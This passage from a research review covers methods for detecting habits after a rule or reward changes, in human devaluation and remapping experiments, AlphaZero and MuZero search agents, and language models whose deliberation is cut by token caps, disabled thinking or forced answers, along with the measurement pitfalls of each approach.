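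Rafei's two tests differed in both what changed and how people had to respond, and either difference could explain the results. In one test, the correct key changed and people had to press a different one, while in the other, the value of the outcome changed and people had to refrain from pressing.

Two other experiments suggest that the required response matters more. As Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe, Luque and colleagues devalued an outcome but had people make a different response instead of holding back. People were slower to respond correctly for devalued outcomes than for valued ones. This delay grew with training and was detectable only under time pressure. In *Switching gears*, Hennessy and colleagues (2025) raised the value of some outcomes and lowered the value of others after a single day of training. According to Rafei and colleagues, Hennessy's team found signs of habit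 only where an outcome had gained value and people had to respond. The evidence that less time made people more habitual was tentative and limited to younger adults.

Rafei and colleagues propose an experiment that tests the same people while independently varying what changes and how they must respond. Until someone runs it, a failure to find habits under devaluation is only weak evidence that people had not learned them.

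### When people still want the outcome

A devaluation test can also produce the opposite error, indicating a habit where there is none. This can happen when the outcome keeps its value, because people then have a good reason to keep pressing for it.

Participants in the snack experiments knew that nobody would make them eat the snacks they earned during the test. They could have kept pressing because they wanted something to take home, thought a higher total was a better performance, or were bored. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues mention a similar experiment by Hogarth and Chase, who tried to devalue tobacco by letting smokers smoke as much as they wanted. The smokers kept working for cigarettes, knowing that they would want them later.

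Eating can also lower the value of both snacks. A participant who is too full to care about either may press equally for both, and so look habitual when an experimenter compares the two. In the reanalysed data from both replications, liking also fell for the snack that was supposed to keep its value.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by using money. Their participants pressed keys to earn equally valuable gold bars and diamonds. A message then announced a crisis in which one of the two, for example gold, would cost them money. Before the test, participants rated how pleasant they found each on a scale from −5 to 5.

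A statistical analysis sorted the 107 participants into 71 who clearly changed their behaviour and 36 who changed it less, although most of those 36 still cut their pressing for the devalued outcome more than their pressing for the still-valued one. Of the participants trained for three days, 40 of 52 clearly changed, compared with 31 of 55 trained for one day. If practice were making people habitual, the three-day group should have had the smaller share. The researchers suggest that people with more practice understood the task better and were less confused by the announcement.

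The correlation between people's ratings and their changes in behaviour was 0.32 in the money experiment, and 0.20 and 0.28 in the two snack datasets. Changes in hunger did not predict changes in behaviour in either snack dataset, so asking whether people are full is a poor substitute for asking whether they still like the food.

These correlations are too weak to explain most of the apparent habits. A single rating is an imprecise measure of how much someone wants something, so the true relation could be stronger, but people must also differ for other reasons. The study also lacked a group that used the original snack procedure, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from using money. The critique shows that some people classified as habitual probably wanted the outcome, but it doesn't show how many.

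Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found that the score itself could also misclassify people. The score was the drop in pressing for the devalued outcome minus any drop for the valued one. Suppose one person presses twice per trial for each outcome during training, then stops pressing only for the devalued one, for a score of 2. Another person presses 20 times per trial for each and cuts only the devalued one to 12, for a score of 8. The second person looks more responsive to the change, although only the first has fully complied. In the data, some people who never pressed for the devalued outcome during the test ended up in the "insensitive" group because they had hardly pressed during training.

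### Remembering an outcome and accepting its new value

One check is to ask people what they know, as Rafei and colleagues did with their quiz on which building led to which outcome. If people who don't know an answer guess between two outcomes, they will be right half the time. The fall in average scores from 93% to 79% would then mean that people knew about 86% of the answers at first and about 57% just before the test.

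People who scored lower before the experimenters went over the missed questions still tended to have a higher Habit Index in the test. The correlation was −0.39, excluding the two people who had reversed the instruction. People may be able to repeat an answer they have just heard but not be able to use it a few minutes later, when they have only half a second to respond. Another possible explanation is that less attentive people did worse on both the questions and the test.

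Excluding everyone with poor knowledge of the outcomes could create a different problem. Rafei and colleagues point out that people may lose track of outcomes as a natural part of forming a habit, since someone who knows which key to press no longer needs to remember what it leads to. If so, the excluded people may include those with the strongest habits. Reminding everyone of the outcomes throughout training might avoid this, but it might also prevent the habit from forming.

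Participants can know which outcome follows without accepting its new value. They may remember that the blue building leads to landscapes but not take in that Sam is bored with them. Or they may not care, since the outcomes were only pictures with points attached. Rafei and colleagues did not check whether participants had accepted the new value. A few participants passed the quiz but kept pressing for the devalued outcome at every preparation time. They might look completely habitual, but the researchers suspect they had never adopted the new goal.

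In animal experiments, researchers check whether the food has lost its value by offering it and seeing whether the animal still eats it. With people, they can ask for ratings after the change or offer a choice between the two outcomes. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues recommend including each person's result in the analysis, because a large average drop in liking can hide people whose liking did not change. They also recommend attaching a real loss to the devalued outcome and removing other reasons to pursue it.

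The fruit game that Watson and colleagues used in their brain-scanning experiment includes several of these checks. Participants learned whether to press left or right to get the fruit inside a box, based on the fruit shown on the outside. Before each test block, they saw all six inside fruits, with a red cross through the two that would now lose them points. They then had to pick out those two from a rearranged display. If they chose wrongly, they saw the crosses again and repeated the check.

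Some blocks had no devalued fruits, so participants could give the response they had learned. The median participant was 97% correct in these blocks, which showed that people had not forgotten the trained responses. After the scan, the researchers tested participants' knowledge of the links between fruits and keys, and the median score was 100%. These checks make it less likely that participants slipped simply because they didn't know the links. However, the devalued fruits changed from block to block, so someone who passed the checks could still confuse the current pair of devalued fruits with an earlier one.

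In a remapping test, experimenters can more easily confirm that people can follow the new rule, because people can practise it at their own pace. The same kind of practice would change what a devaluation test measures. If people practise leaving the key alone whenever the blue building appears, they learn a new response to that building and no longer need to think about the landscape. Experimenters who use devaluation therefore have to rely more on questions, ratings and choices about the outcomes.

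### The same checks for an AI system

Researchers testing an AI system need to confirm that it can state the new rule, that it follows the rule with a full deliberation budget, and that its prompt or simulator contains the new reward. Unlike when testing people, they can inspect a prompt or reward function directly, but each check can still give a misleading result.

Asking a language model to state the new rule in its own words shows that the rule is in the prompt and that the model can repeat it. But the model may state the rule correctly and then choose an action that breaks it, so this check is as limited as quizzing people about outcomes.

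Watching the model follow the new rule with a full budget is a better check, provided that the old rule would have led to a different action. Otherwise, a model that does the right thing may be continuing a familiar sequence without using the task description. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took language models partway through tasks in simulated environments and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The models could still see their earlier actions and the current situation, and their instructions allowed them to ask what the task was. In a text-based household, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol still took an action in 81% of its responses, and in 99.7% when the situation suggested an obvious next step.

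Liu and colleagues also ran a test that closely resembles remapping. They kept the history and current situation the same but replaced the task with a complete new one for which the next recorded action was wrong. For example, the recorded action might be to choose the blue version of a product when the new task asks for red. They measured how often the model still chose the recorded action. In most settings, it did so more often as training on recorded examples went on, so earlier versions of the same model can serve as a group with minimal training.

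Before counting these errors, the researchers replayed the environment to make sure the new task was achievable from that point. They also had people check that the old action conflicted with the new task. Any test of this kind should include both precautions, because an old response is not a mistake if it is still a sensible step towards the new goal.

A devaluation test for a language model might tell it that the user no longer wants the product, so that the correct response is to buy nothing. But the model also buys nothing if the token limit cuts it off before it names an action, which is another case of accidental success. Researchers should therefore require the model to state its decision to stop, and should count missing answers separately.

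The full-budget check can create a false budget gap if researchers use the same runs to select test items and to score them. Suppose a model gives the old response on a random 30% of runs, whatever its budget. If the researchers keep only the items it answered correctly with a full budget, the rate of old responses in those full-budget runs is 0% by construction. The rate with a small budget is still 30%, so there appears to be a 30-point gap even though the budget has no effect. Scoring the selected items on a fresh set of full-budget runs returns the full-budget rate to 30% and removes the gap.

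For a planning program, changing the reward in the simulator may not be enough. Suppose a program is trained to solve a maze where the east exit is worth 10 points and the west exit 5, and a researcher then changes the east exit to 0. The program searches three moves ahead, too few to reach either exit, and then uses a trained network to estimate the value of the positions it reaches. The network still gives about 9 points to positions near the east exit and 4 to those near the west, so the program heads east. More searching at the same depth makes no difference, because the new reward never enters the calculation.

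The researcher can check this by starting the program close enough to both exits for its search to reach them. If it now goes west, the simulator contains the new reward, and outdated estimates caused the error when the program started further away. If it still goes east, the search is probably using the old reward.

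## Limiting search in planning and game-playing agents

AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, is the closest artificial counterpart to a person answering under a deadline. An experimenter can set exactly how much programs of this type search before each move, or remove the search. For any position, AlphaZero's trained network outputs a probability for each legal move (the policy) and an estimate of the game's outcome (the value). A tree search uses both to examine possible continuations before the program moves.

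The policy prior is the set of probabilities that the network gives to the search. Without search, the program acts on these probabilities directly, so they are its fast policy. The deliberation budget is the number of simulations the search runs, each of which explores one line of play.

### How the search chooses what to examine

Each simulation starts at the current position and follows the highest-scoring moves through the tree until it reaches an untried move. The program adds the resulting position to the tree, gets the value network's estimate for it, and uses that estimate to update the average value of every move along the path. After the last simulation, the program either plays the most visited move or picks one at random in proportion to visit counts.

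Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, give the usual rule for scoring a move *a* during the search:

score(a) = Q(a) + C × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

For a move a, Q(a) is the average result of the simulations through it so far, P(a) is its prior probability, and n(a) is the number of times it has been visited. N is the number of visits to the position where the program is choosing, and C is a constant that sets how much the second term counts.

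The second term is a bonus for moves that the search has visited rarely. It shrinks each time the search visits the move and grows slowly as the search visits other moves. Because the bonus is proportional to the prior, the search can take a long time to first visit a move that training made improbable.

### How many simulations it takes to drop an old move

Suppose an agent has two actions, and training has given the old one a prior of 0.9 and the new one a prior of 0.1. An experimenter then changes the simulator's rewards so that the old action returns 0.2 and the new one returns 0.8. In this example, C is 1, N starts at 1, and Q is 0 for any action the search has not visited.

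On the first simulation, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, so the search takes the old action. If it has tried nothing else before simulation k, then N is k and the old action has k − 1 visits. From the second simulation on, the scores are therefore

old: 0.2 + 0.9 × √k / k = 0.2 + 0.9 / √k

new: 0 + 0.1 × √k

At simulation 17, the old action still has the higher score, 0.418 to 0.412. At simulation 18, the new action leads by 0.424 to 0.412, and the search tries it for the first time. The new action returns 0.8, which raises its score to 1.02 on the next simulation. The search keeps choosing it, and at simulation 35 it becomes the most visited action, by 18 visits to 17.

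With equal priors of 0.5, the new action leads by the third simulation, even if the search breaks the initial tie in favour of the old one. Under the trained prior, the new action takes 32 more simulations to lead, and a search with fewer than 18 simulations never tries it.

The number 35 depends on how bad the old action has become as well as on the strength of the habit, so it doesn't measure the habit's strength alone. With the same prior of 0.9, the new action would not take the lead until simulation 83 if the old action returned 0.5 instead of 0.2, but it would lead by the third simulation if the old action returned −0.5.

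The rate of old responses also depends on how the agent uses visit counts to choose an action. After 100 simulations, the old action has 17 visits and the new one has 83. An agent that plays the most visited action always gives the new response, while one that picks actions in proportion to their visits gives the old response 17% of the time.

### When the value network is out of date too

The example assumes that every simulation returns the revised reward. In a longer task, such as the earlier maze with two exits, the search may stop before reaching the reward and rely on a value network trained on the old one.

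Suppose the network still gives 0.8 to positions after the old action and 0.2 to positions after the new one. The search now runs 80 simulations before the new action's score even draws level. When the search finally tries the new action, it gets back 0.2 and returns to the old one. This table compares the two cases for an agent that picks in proportion to visits, or in proportion to the prior when it has no search:

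| Simulations | Old responses if the search reaches the revised reward | Old responses if the value network is out of date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 17 | 100% | 100% |
| 35 | 49% | 100% |
| 100 | 17% | 99% |

The budget gap between no search and 100 simulations is 73 percentage points in the first case and −9 points in the second. Both agents have the same prior and face the same revised reward. The agent with the negative gap has learned behaviour that is harder to correct, because its search favours the old choice.

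A somewhat larger budget may not help immediately, even when the search gets deep enough to find the revised reward, because Q is an average that includes all earlier simulations. If 50 simulations have returned an outdated 0.8 for the old action, another 50 must return 0.2 to bring the average down to 0.5.

### People who plan a few steps and then rely on habit

People may also combine planning with stored values. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, proposed that a person imagines the first few steps after a choice and then relies on a stored estimate for everything beyond them. For a person who plans three steps ahead, the value of an action is

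r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³Q_habit

Here r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards the person foresees, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards, and Q_habit is the stored value of continuing from the last imagined situation. The choice is purely habitual when there are no planning steps, because only the stored value remains, but that value no longer matters once there are enough steps.

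In the experiment, participants played a game where they made two choices in a row and ended up in one of four places, only one of which held a reward. Each choice led to its usual destination 70% of the time and to another one 30% of the time. The reward stayed in the same place for about five trials, then moved. Fifteen people had 2 seconds for each response, and another 15 had 700 milliseconds.

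People's first choices show how far ahead they planned. Suppose a participant's first choice leads to its usual destination, but their second leads to an unusual one, where they find the reward. Someone who plans both steps will switch their first choice next time, because the other option more often leads to the place with the reward. Someone who plans only one step will repeat their first choice to get back to the intermediate place, which now has a higher stored value. A purely habitual person repeats any rewarded first choice, like the model-free chooser in the spaceship task.

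The group with 2 seconds showed more two-step planning. The group with 700 milliseconds showed more of the one-step pattern, but only after rewarded trials. In both groups, the models that best fitted the first choices combined one-step and two-step planning and had no purely habitual component. Time pressure seems to have made people plan less far ahead rather than stop planning.

Keramati and colleagues use "habit" to mean a value learned from recent rewards, which is a weaker definition than the one used here. The reward kept moving over about 400 trials, and participants had to discover each move for themselves. The experiment supports an account of how people combine planning with stored values, but does not show that people keep making a well-practised response after a change they know about.

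### Mazes with moved openings

Tamassia and Böhmer tested what happens when an AlphaZero agent's surroundings change after training. The agent had to cross an 8 × 8 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, passing through two horizontal walls with one opening each. In one training maze, the first opening was on the left and the second on the right, and in the other the sides were reversed. They trained agents with 64 simulations per move and then moved one or both openings. The search could use the new layout, but the network had not been retrained.

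An agent that reached the goal after t moves scored 0.95^t, and one that had not reached it after 100 moves scored 0. Since the trip takes at least 14 moves, no agent could score more than about 0.49. The researchers averaged the scores over 10 trained networks with 10 test runs each, at a range of planning budgets.

When both openings had switched sides, standard AlphaZero scored poorly even with a relatively large search budget. A modified version called Extra-Deep Planning solved the same mazes with a small budget. Comparing the standard agent's scores at small and large budgets would have shown little difference, even though its network was guiding it toward wrong moves.

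The policy prior was probably not the main cause. A version of AlphaZero whose search ignores the prior did better than the standard version in some mazes where only one opening had moved, but still far worse than the modified agent. When the researchers varied C, both versions of AlphaZero did best at 0 or 0.1, where the prior has little or no influence. Outdated value estimates are a likelier explanation for the failures that remained.

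These estimates are slow to correct because an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is and receives no penalty. Suppose the network still gives a high value to the square in front of an opening that is now closed. In a simulated path, the agent can bump into the wall repeatedly and still receive that high value at the end, reduced only by the 5% discount per move. After ten bumps, about 60% of the value remains.

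Extra-Deep Planning blocks any simulated move that returns to a square already on the same path. It also sets C to 0 and keeps the useful part of the search tree after each real move. All three changes helped, but blocking loops mattered most. Without it, the score dropped to zero or nearly zero at every budget tested.

The researchers then placed the agent at one square in a changed maze and let it build a tree of 512 positions. Without loop blocking, the search stayed near the old route and never got past the wall. With loop blocking, it reached the goal many times on the same budget. So if an agent keeps its old response despite a large search budget, the search may be wasting its simulations, and adding more without changing the search method may not help.

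The experiments changed the walls but kept the goal in the bottom right corner, so the agent's errors show persistence with an old route rather than neglect of a revised objective. The score measures old responses only indirectly, because an agent can also score zero by wandering aimlessly. The map of simulated visits is more direct evidence, but it covers only one starting square.

Tamassia and Böhmer describe two earlier studies of similar problems. Min and Motani introduced Brick Tic-Tac-Toe, an extended version of tic-tac-toe, to test AlphaZero on configurations it had not trained on. They found that training on more varied configurations helped it adapt. Pettet and colleagues developed policy-augmented search, which keeps learned action values outside the search tree and combines them with the search's own estimates. A single adjustable weight sets the influence of old learning, which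 makes that influence easier to see. However, if the old values get enough weight, the agent will keep choosing the old action even when the search correctly rates another action higher.

### Moving the reward itself

*Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) compares two ways of using a learned model in an experiment where the goal moved. A decision-time planner works out a choice for the current situation, usually discards the calculation, and starts again at the next step. A background planner uses the model to improve its stored values between choices, then acts by looking them up.

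In a simple grid world, the researchers moved the goal to a different square after 25 episodes. Both planners started with a deliberately misleading model and had to correct it through experience, first for the original goal and then for the new one. For each goal, the decision-time planner did better at first, but the background planner later overtook it.

The decision-time planner in this experiment was less thorough than the background planner. It made one round of improvements to a fixed policy, while the background planner kept calculating until its values stopped changing. Thorough planning was therefore a disadvantage as long as the model was wrong. Alver and Precup saw the same pattern when they gave both planners a series of ready-made models with the goal in different places. The less thorough planner did better with the most misleading models, and the more thorough one with models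 close to the truth.

Nobody gave the agents the new goal when it moved, so their early errors don't show that they ignored it. A researcher could test for habits by putting the new goal into the model immediately and then varying how much the agent plans. The same paper also reports transfer experiments with neural networks, but those changed the observations, not the reward.

If a background planner has already updated its values for the new goal, limiting its computation when it chooses would reveal nothing about it, because it can look up the new response, as an agent with a successor representation can.

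### What the network does without search

Removing the search can expose errors even when nothing has changed. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) examined AlphaZero's network outputs directly in noughts and crosses, a 4 × 4 version of it, and Connect Four. These games are solved, so the researchers could compare the network's estimates with the correct outcomes.

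AlphaZero quickly learned to play noughts and crosses optimally with search, but its value output was wrong for many positions, especially ones it had rarely or never visited in training. Sometimes the policy output picked a winning move while the value output predicted a loss.

To find such positions in the larger games, the researchers had the program play against itself and make the move that its search rated least likely. In 100,000 games of each, they found more than 10,000 endgame positions with large value errors in the 4 × 4 game and more than 50,000 in Connect Four.

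These errors are not habits, because the rules and the objective stayed the same. A fair test of an AlphaZero agent should therefore measure how much search improves its choices both before and after the reward changes. Otherwise, a researcher might mistake a network's ordinary inaccuracy for a habit learned under the old reward. Positions where the old action is still correct would serve as a control, like the unchanged symbols in Hardwick's experiment.

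The contradictions also make "no search" ambiguous. A researcher could take the move with the highest policy probability, or look one move ahead and take the move that leads to the highest value. Grupen and colleagues show that these moves can differ, so researchers who report an agent's fast behaviour have to specify which output produced it.

### Searching with a learned model

AlphaZero's search uses the actual rules of the game. Its successor, MuZero, learns its own model, which predicts rewards and future values without reconstructing the board or screen. This makes it harder to revise MuZero's reward. If an experimenter changes the reward in the game but not the network, the search still uses the rewards the network learned to predict, and more simulations will not correct them.

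*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) examines how much MuZero's search contributes after training. It compares versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including Go, Sokoban and video games. On a scale where a random policy scores 0% and full MuZero scores 100%, a version limited to one-step planning reached a median of 46.7%. The median was 68.5% for a version that used deeper search only to compute what the network should learn and did not search before acting.

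This happens because MuZero, like AlphaZero, trains its policy to match the results of its own search. The fast policy can learn much of what the search finds, so an agent may show little budget gap on a familiar task even though it learned the right moves through planning. When the task changes, the fast policy has not yet been trained on search results for the new task. Hamrick and colleagues found that planning could make up for small changes in the environment if the model was good enough, but could not by itself produce strong performance in unfamiliar situations.

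*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) suggests a reason. The researchers trained MuZero agents to balance a pole on a cart, land a spacecraft and play the video game Breakout. The less likely a trained agent was to take a sequence of actions, the less accurately its model predicted the rewards for that sequence. Giving up an old response usually requires a sequence that the agent is unlikely to take.

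To separate the parts of the search, the researchers then replaced the value network with simulated play and compared the learned policy prior with a uniform prior, which treats all actions alike. With the uniform prior, planning in the learned model had some success at balancing the pole but failed completely in the other two tasks. With the learned prior, planning did somewhat better than the policy alone in the first two tasks but not in Breakout. Searches that used the true rules instead of the learned model did much better in the pole task with either prior.

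The prior in MuZero therefore saves time and keeps the search among actions for which the model is fairly accurate. Removing it to free an agent from an old response could make the agent search where its predictions are poor. He et al. did not change the reward, but their results suggest that MuZero would often have trouble finding a new response far from those it was trained on, even if it had the correct new reward.

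Their method would also help explain why an agent keeps an old response after the rewards change. If replacing the policy prior with a uniform one removes the response, the policy prior was probably responsible. If replacing the value network with simulated play to the end of the task removes it, the value estimates were probably out of date. If neither change removes it but using the true rules and rewards does, the learned model is probably at fault. Comparing budgets alone cannot separate these causes.

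### A network that plans without a search program

Some agents have no separate search to switch off. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Planning ahead helps because a bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network has no built-in model of the game or search procedure. It is recurrent, which means it feeds its internal state back into itself, and it does this three times before each move.

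The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the network's internal state for each square of the board. One predicted whether and from which direction the player would next step onto the square, and another whether and in which direction the player would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. In some puzzles, the network first formed a short route that would not work, then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

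Bush and colleagues tested whether these routes affected behaviour by altering the network's internal state to favour a longer route over the short one it would normally take. When they did this for the player's own route, the network followed the longer route and solved the puzzle in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which of its three layers they altered. For routes along which it pushed a box, the change succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases. Comparable changes to the internal state in random directions succeeded about a third of the time or less.

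The researchers also gave the network more time by making it stand still for five moves at the start of a puzzle, which allowed 15 extra rounds of internal computation. The routes they read from its internal state then predicted its later moves more accurately. The extra time also let the network solve some additional puzzles, and this benefit emerged during training along with its internal representation of routes.

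A test for habits could use a similar delay as the larger budget, but the network's normal behaviour would be a poor choice for the smaller one. The network already plans during the three rounds before each move, so its normal response is not purely habitual. An AlphaZero agent with no simulations gives a much clearer baseline.

The main experiments did not change the reward, and the network has no input for reward changes, such as one target becoming worth more than another. Its input does include the targets' positions. But if a researcher moved a target, a correct first move would not show whether the network had planned a new route or used a fast learned policy that takes the target's position into account.

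## How to cut a language model's deliberation and check that the cut worked

An experimenter can limit a language model's deliberation by shortening the text it writes before its answer, since each new token can build on the earlier ones. They can also limit it by using fewer of the network's layers, which every token normally passes through in order. Someone who runs the model directly can set the exact number of tokens or layers, much as they can set the number of simulations in AlphaZero. The controls available to ordinary users are often less exact, and some also change the prompt.

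### Asking a model to think less

Telling a model to hurry does not limit its computation. Each token still passes through the same layers, and the model can write as many tokens as before. The instruction itself may also change the answer. For example, if the training text often shows hurried people answering carelessly, a model might give more old responses after "answer quickly" without computing any less. By contrast, Hardwick's experiment limited participants' time by showing the symbol later, so the limit did not depend on telling them to hurry.

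Asking for a specific number of tokens works only slightly better. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) asked two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models to keep their reasoning to a target length on grade-school maths problems. Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens on average when asked for 256, and 735 when asked for 1,024. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B used 397 and 565 for the same targets. Quadrupling the target made the models' reasoning only 1.7 and 1.4 times as long, so a requested length is too weak a constraint to serve as a token budget.

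Some models have effort settings such as low, medium and high. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, warn that changing these settings can also change the system prompt or the template, which is the fixed text around the user's question. They tested whether a model that reads "Some boys play" concludes that not all of them do. Qwen3.8-27B drew this conclusion 23 percentage points less often at low effort than with thinking switched off, 17 points less often at its default effort, and equally often at medium effort. This odd order may be chance, because the uncertainty is large. Even so, effort levels may not form an even scale, and the lowest one may still allow some reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro's smallest budget is 128 tokens.

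### Switching thinking off

Turning thinking off in Qwen3 puts an empty reasoning block into the chat template, so the model goes straight to its answer. The model can still reason in the answer itself, though.

In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how often six models still reasoned in their visible answers when thinking was turned off in five of them and set to its minimum in the sixth. Another model, GPT-5.5, judged whether each answer contained a step of inference, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option. Human annotators agreed with its judgments 98.8% of the time on average. With thinking off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still showed inference in 99.9% of its answers to open-ended maths questions.

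How often a model gives only an answer depends heavily on the question's format. Most of the models gave only the answer on about 80% to 100% of yes/no questions, but almost never on open-ended ones. To check whether this was just because the open-ended questions were harder, the researchers rewrote the same maths questions in three formats for Qwen3-32B. It gave only the answer 62.5% of the time when judging whether a proposed answer was correct, 10.5% of the time when choosing from several options, and never when producing the answer itself.

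An explicit instruction to answer without any reasoning reduced visible inference across the models from 5.2% to 0.1% on yes/no questions, from 45.6% to 5.4% on multiple-choice questions, and from 99.7% to 62.0% on open-ended ones. The switch is therefore fairly trustworthy for questions with a few fixed answers, if someone checks the answer text. For open-ended questions, it is no evidence that the model answered without reasoning.

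Some models always think by default, so experimenters have to insert an empty reasoning block, which the models may never have been trained on. Kou and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B gave the same answer to every item when given an empty block. Such a model could look completely habitual in a test with a changed rule, because an answer that doesn't depend on the question won't depend on the new rule either.

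### Supplying the start of the answer

An experimenter can also write the beginning of the response and let the model continue. Lei and colleagues supplied "The answer is" and the opening of a box for the final answer, which leaves little room for reasoning first. This table gives the mean accuracy of four models, the three Qwen3 models in the study and DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| Question type | Thinking off | Also told not to reason | Start of answer supplied |
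|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 83.9% | 83.9% | 74.7% |
| Multiple choice | 77.7% | 72.7% | 59.9% |
| Open-ended | 83.8% | 71.6% | 32.8% |

The large fall on open-ended questions is unsurprising, since the models had to state the result of a calculation without doing any working. The fall on yes/no questions is harder to explain by lost reasoning, because the instruction had already removed nearly all visible inference from those answers without lowering accuracy, yet the supplied opening lowered it by about 9 points. Some of the fall probably comes from the unusual opening itself.

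Some models left the box empty or never closed it, some reasoned inside it, and others gave an answer and then revised it. Lei and colleagues scored the first boxed answer and ignored later corrections. A habit test should do the same, because text written after an answer cannot have influenced it. The experimenter should also limit the length of the answer, because reasoning inside the box can influence it.

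### Unfinished answers that look like errors

A hard cap stops the model after a set number of tokens. It is the only one of the token limits so far that a model cannot exceed, but on its own it often stops the model before it has answered. Verma varied the cap for Qwen3-8B on 1,319 grade-school maths problems and kept everything else the same:

| Cap on new tokens | Correct | Stopped by the cap |
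|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

The model never got to answer most of the problems under the small caps, which lowered its accuracy. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the model needs several hundred tokens of deliberation to solve these problems.

Unfinished answers can make the rate of old responses almost meaningless. Suppose a model faces 100 questions with a changed rule, and a small cap cuts it off on 60 of them. Of its 40 answers, 8 are old responses. The rate is 8% if the researcher keeps the unfinished runs in the total and 20% if the researcher leaves them out. If the model had been forced to answer every question, the rate could have been anywhere from 8% to 68%. Leaving out the unfinished runs also favours questions that need little reasoning, which may be the ones where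 the model is least likely to give the old response.

The program that extracts answers can record ones the model never gave. With thinking on and a cap of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B used all 256 on reasoning and wrote no answer, but still scored 8.4%. The program presumably found some correct numbers in the unfinished reasoning. In a habit test, a model might begin by recalling the old rule to reject it, and a program that searched the unfinished text could record an old response. Verma also scored one saved set of responses with three extraction rules and got accuracies from 54.6% to 90.4%.

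Capping a model's thinking can make a little deliberation look worse than none. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) compared the same models with thinking off and with thinking capped. Accuracy was higher with thinking off in 7 of 12 comparisons, mainly because the capped runs often contained no readable answer. In the earlier setup that led to the project, capped thinking had produced no readable answer to any of 556 questions. If a researcher scored missing answers as errors, results like these would suggest that thinking harms the model, when the cap had only prevented it from answering.

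### Stopping the reasoning and forcing an answer

When the reasoning reaches the cap, the program stops it and makes the model answer by inserting the marker that closes the reasoning block, followed if necessary by the start of the answer. This is the closest equivalent to Hardwick's last tone, because the model has to respond with whatever it has worked out so far.

Kou and colleagues used this method to vary only the amount of thinking. They kept a model's weights, template and sampling settings the same and stopped its reasoning after between 64 and 2,048 tokens, or let it finish naturally. They repeated each condition with three random seeds and plotted the results against the number of tokens the model had actually used. The actual number matters because a cap has no effect on reasoning that would have ended sooner. For example, if a model normally stops after 300 tokens, caps of 512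 and 1,024 give the same condition.

Their results also show why two budgets are too few. Compared with thinking off, Qwen3-8B took "some" to mean "not all" 37 points more often with 128 tokens and 5 points more often with 512, but 22 points less often with 1,024. As the budget grew, the model shifted first towards this everyday meaning and then towards the strictly logical one, on which "some" can include "all". Comparing thinking off with only 512 tokens would have shown almost no change, and comparing it with only 128 would have given the wrong direction for the effect at 1,024. No rule changed in this experiment, so it did not test for habits, but a habit could follow a similar curve.

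How the program ends the reasoning can also affect the answer. Qwen3's own stop phrase mentions that the user has limited time, so using it brings back the problem with telling a model to hurry. Kou and colleagues therefore also ended the reasoning with only the closing marker. At 1,024 tokens, the two methods gave similar results, reductions of 22 and 24 points. The phrase may matter more at small budgets. With the phrase, a 128-token budget raised the everyday reading by 37 points. When the researchers cut complete reasoning traces after 128 tokens and added only the marker, the everyday reading rose by 16 points. The two experiments used different sets of items, so the phrase may not explain the difference, but leaving it out is safer.

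Cutting a complete trace also lets the experimenter see when the answer to a particular question changes, without the random differences between separate runs. The program records one full line of reasoning, then returns to several earlier points and forces an answer at each. In Qwen3-8B, 67% of traces gave the everyday reading at some early cut and the logical reading at the end. As a check, the researchers cut the trace before its first token. This produced the everyday reading 35.8% of the time, close to the 38.8% they found with thinking switched off.

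A model forced to answer partway through its reasoning may give a different answer from the one its text so far suggests. In one trace about whether "Some elephants are mammals" is a good description, the model was cut off just after suggesting that the answer might be no, but it answered yes.

Some models cope badly with a sudden stop. Qwen3.5-9B gave an invalid answer at one or more of the cuts in 1,163 of 1,800 traces. Kou and colleagues could use only the other 637, which may not be typical. An alternative is to read the probabilities of the allowed answers directly. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *S1Arena-MM*, recorded one line of reasoning of up to 2,048 tokens for each question, cut it to shorter lengths, closed it in the usual way for each model and compared the probabilities of the answer labels. They rescaled these to add up to 1:

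P(label *k*) = *p*ₖ / (sum of *p* over all the allowed labels)

Rescaling the probabilities of the allowed labels to sum to 100% always gives an answer, even when the model was about to write something else. Suppose the old response has a probability of 0.3%, the new one has 0.1%, and almost all the rest belongs to words that continue the reasoning. After rescaling, the old response appears to have a probability of 75%. A researcher should therefore also report the total probability of the allowed labels before rescaling, which here is only 0.4%.

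Sampled answers and label probabilities can also disagree. Kou and colleagues tested Phi-4-reasoning on questions such as whether "good" implies "not excellent". The share of sampled answers giving the everyday reading jumped to 41% after 32 tokens of reasoning, but the average log-odds of the two labels moved only from −1.08 to −1.00. If the two measures disagree about a habitual response, the apparent change may come from how the model formats its answer.

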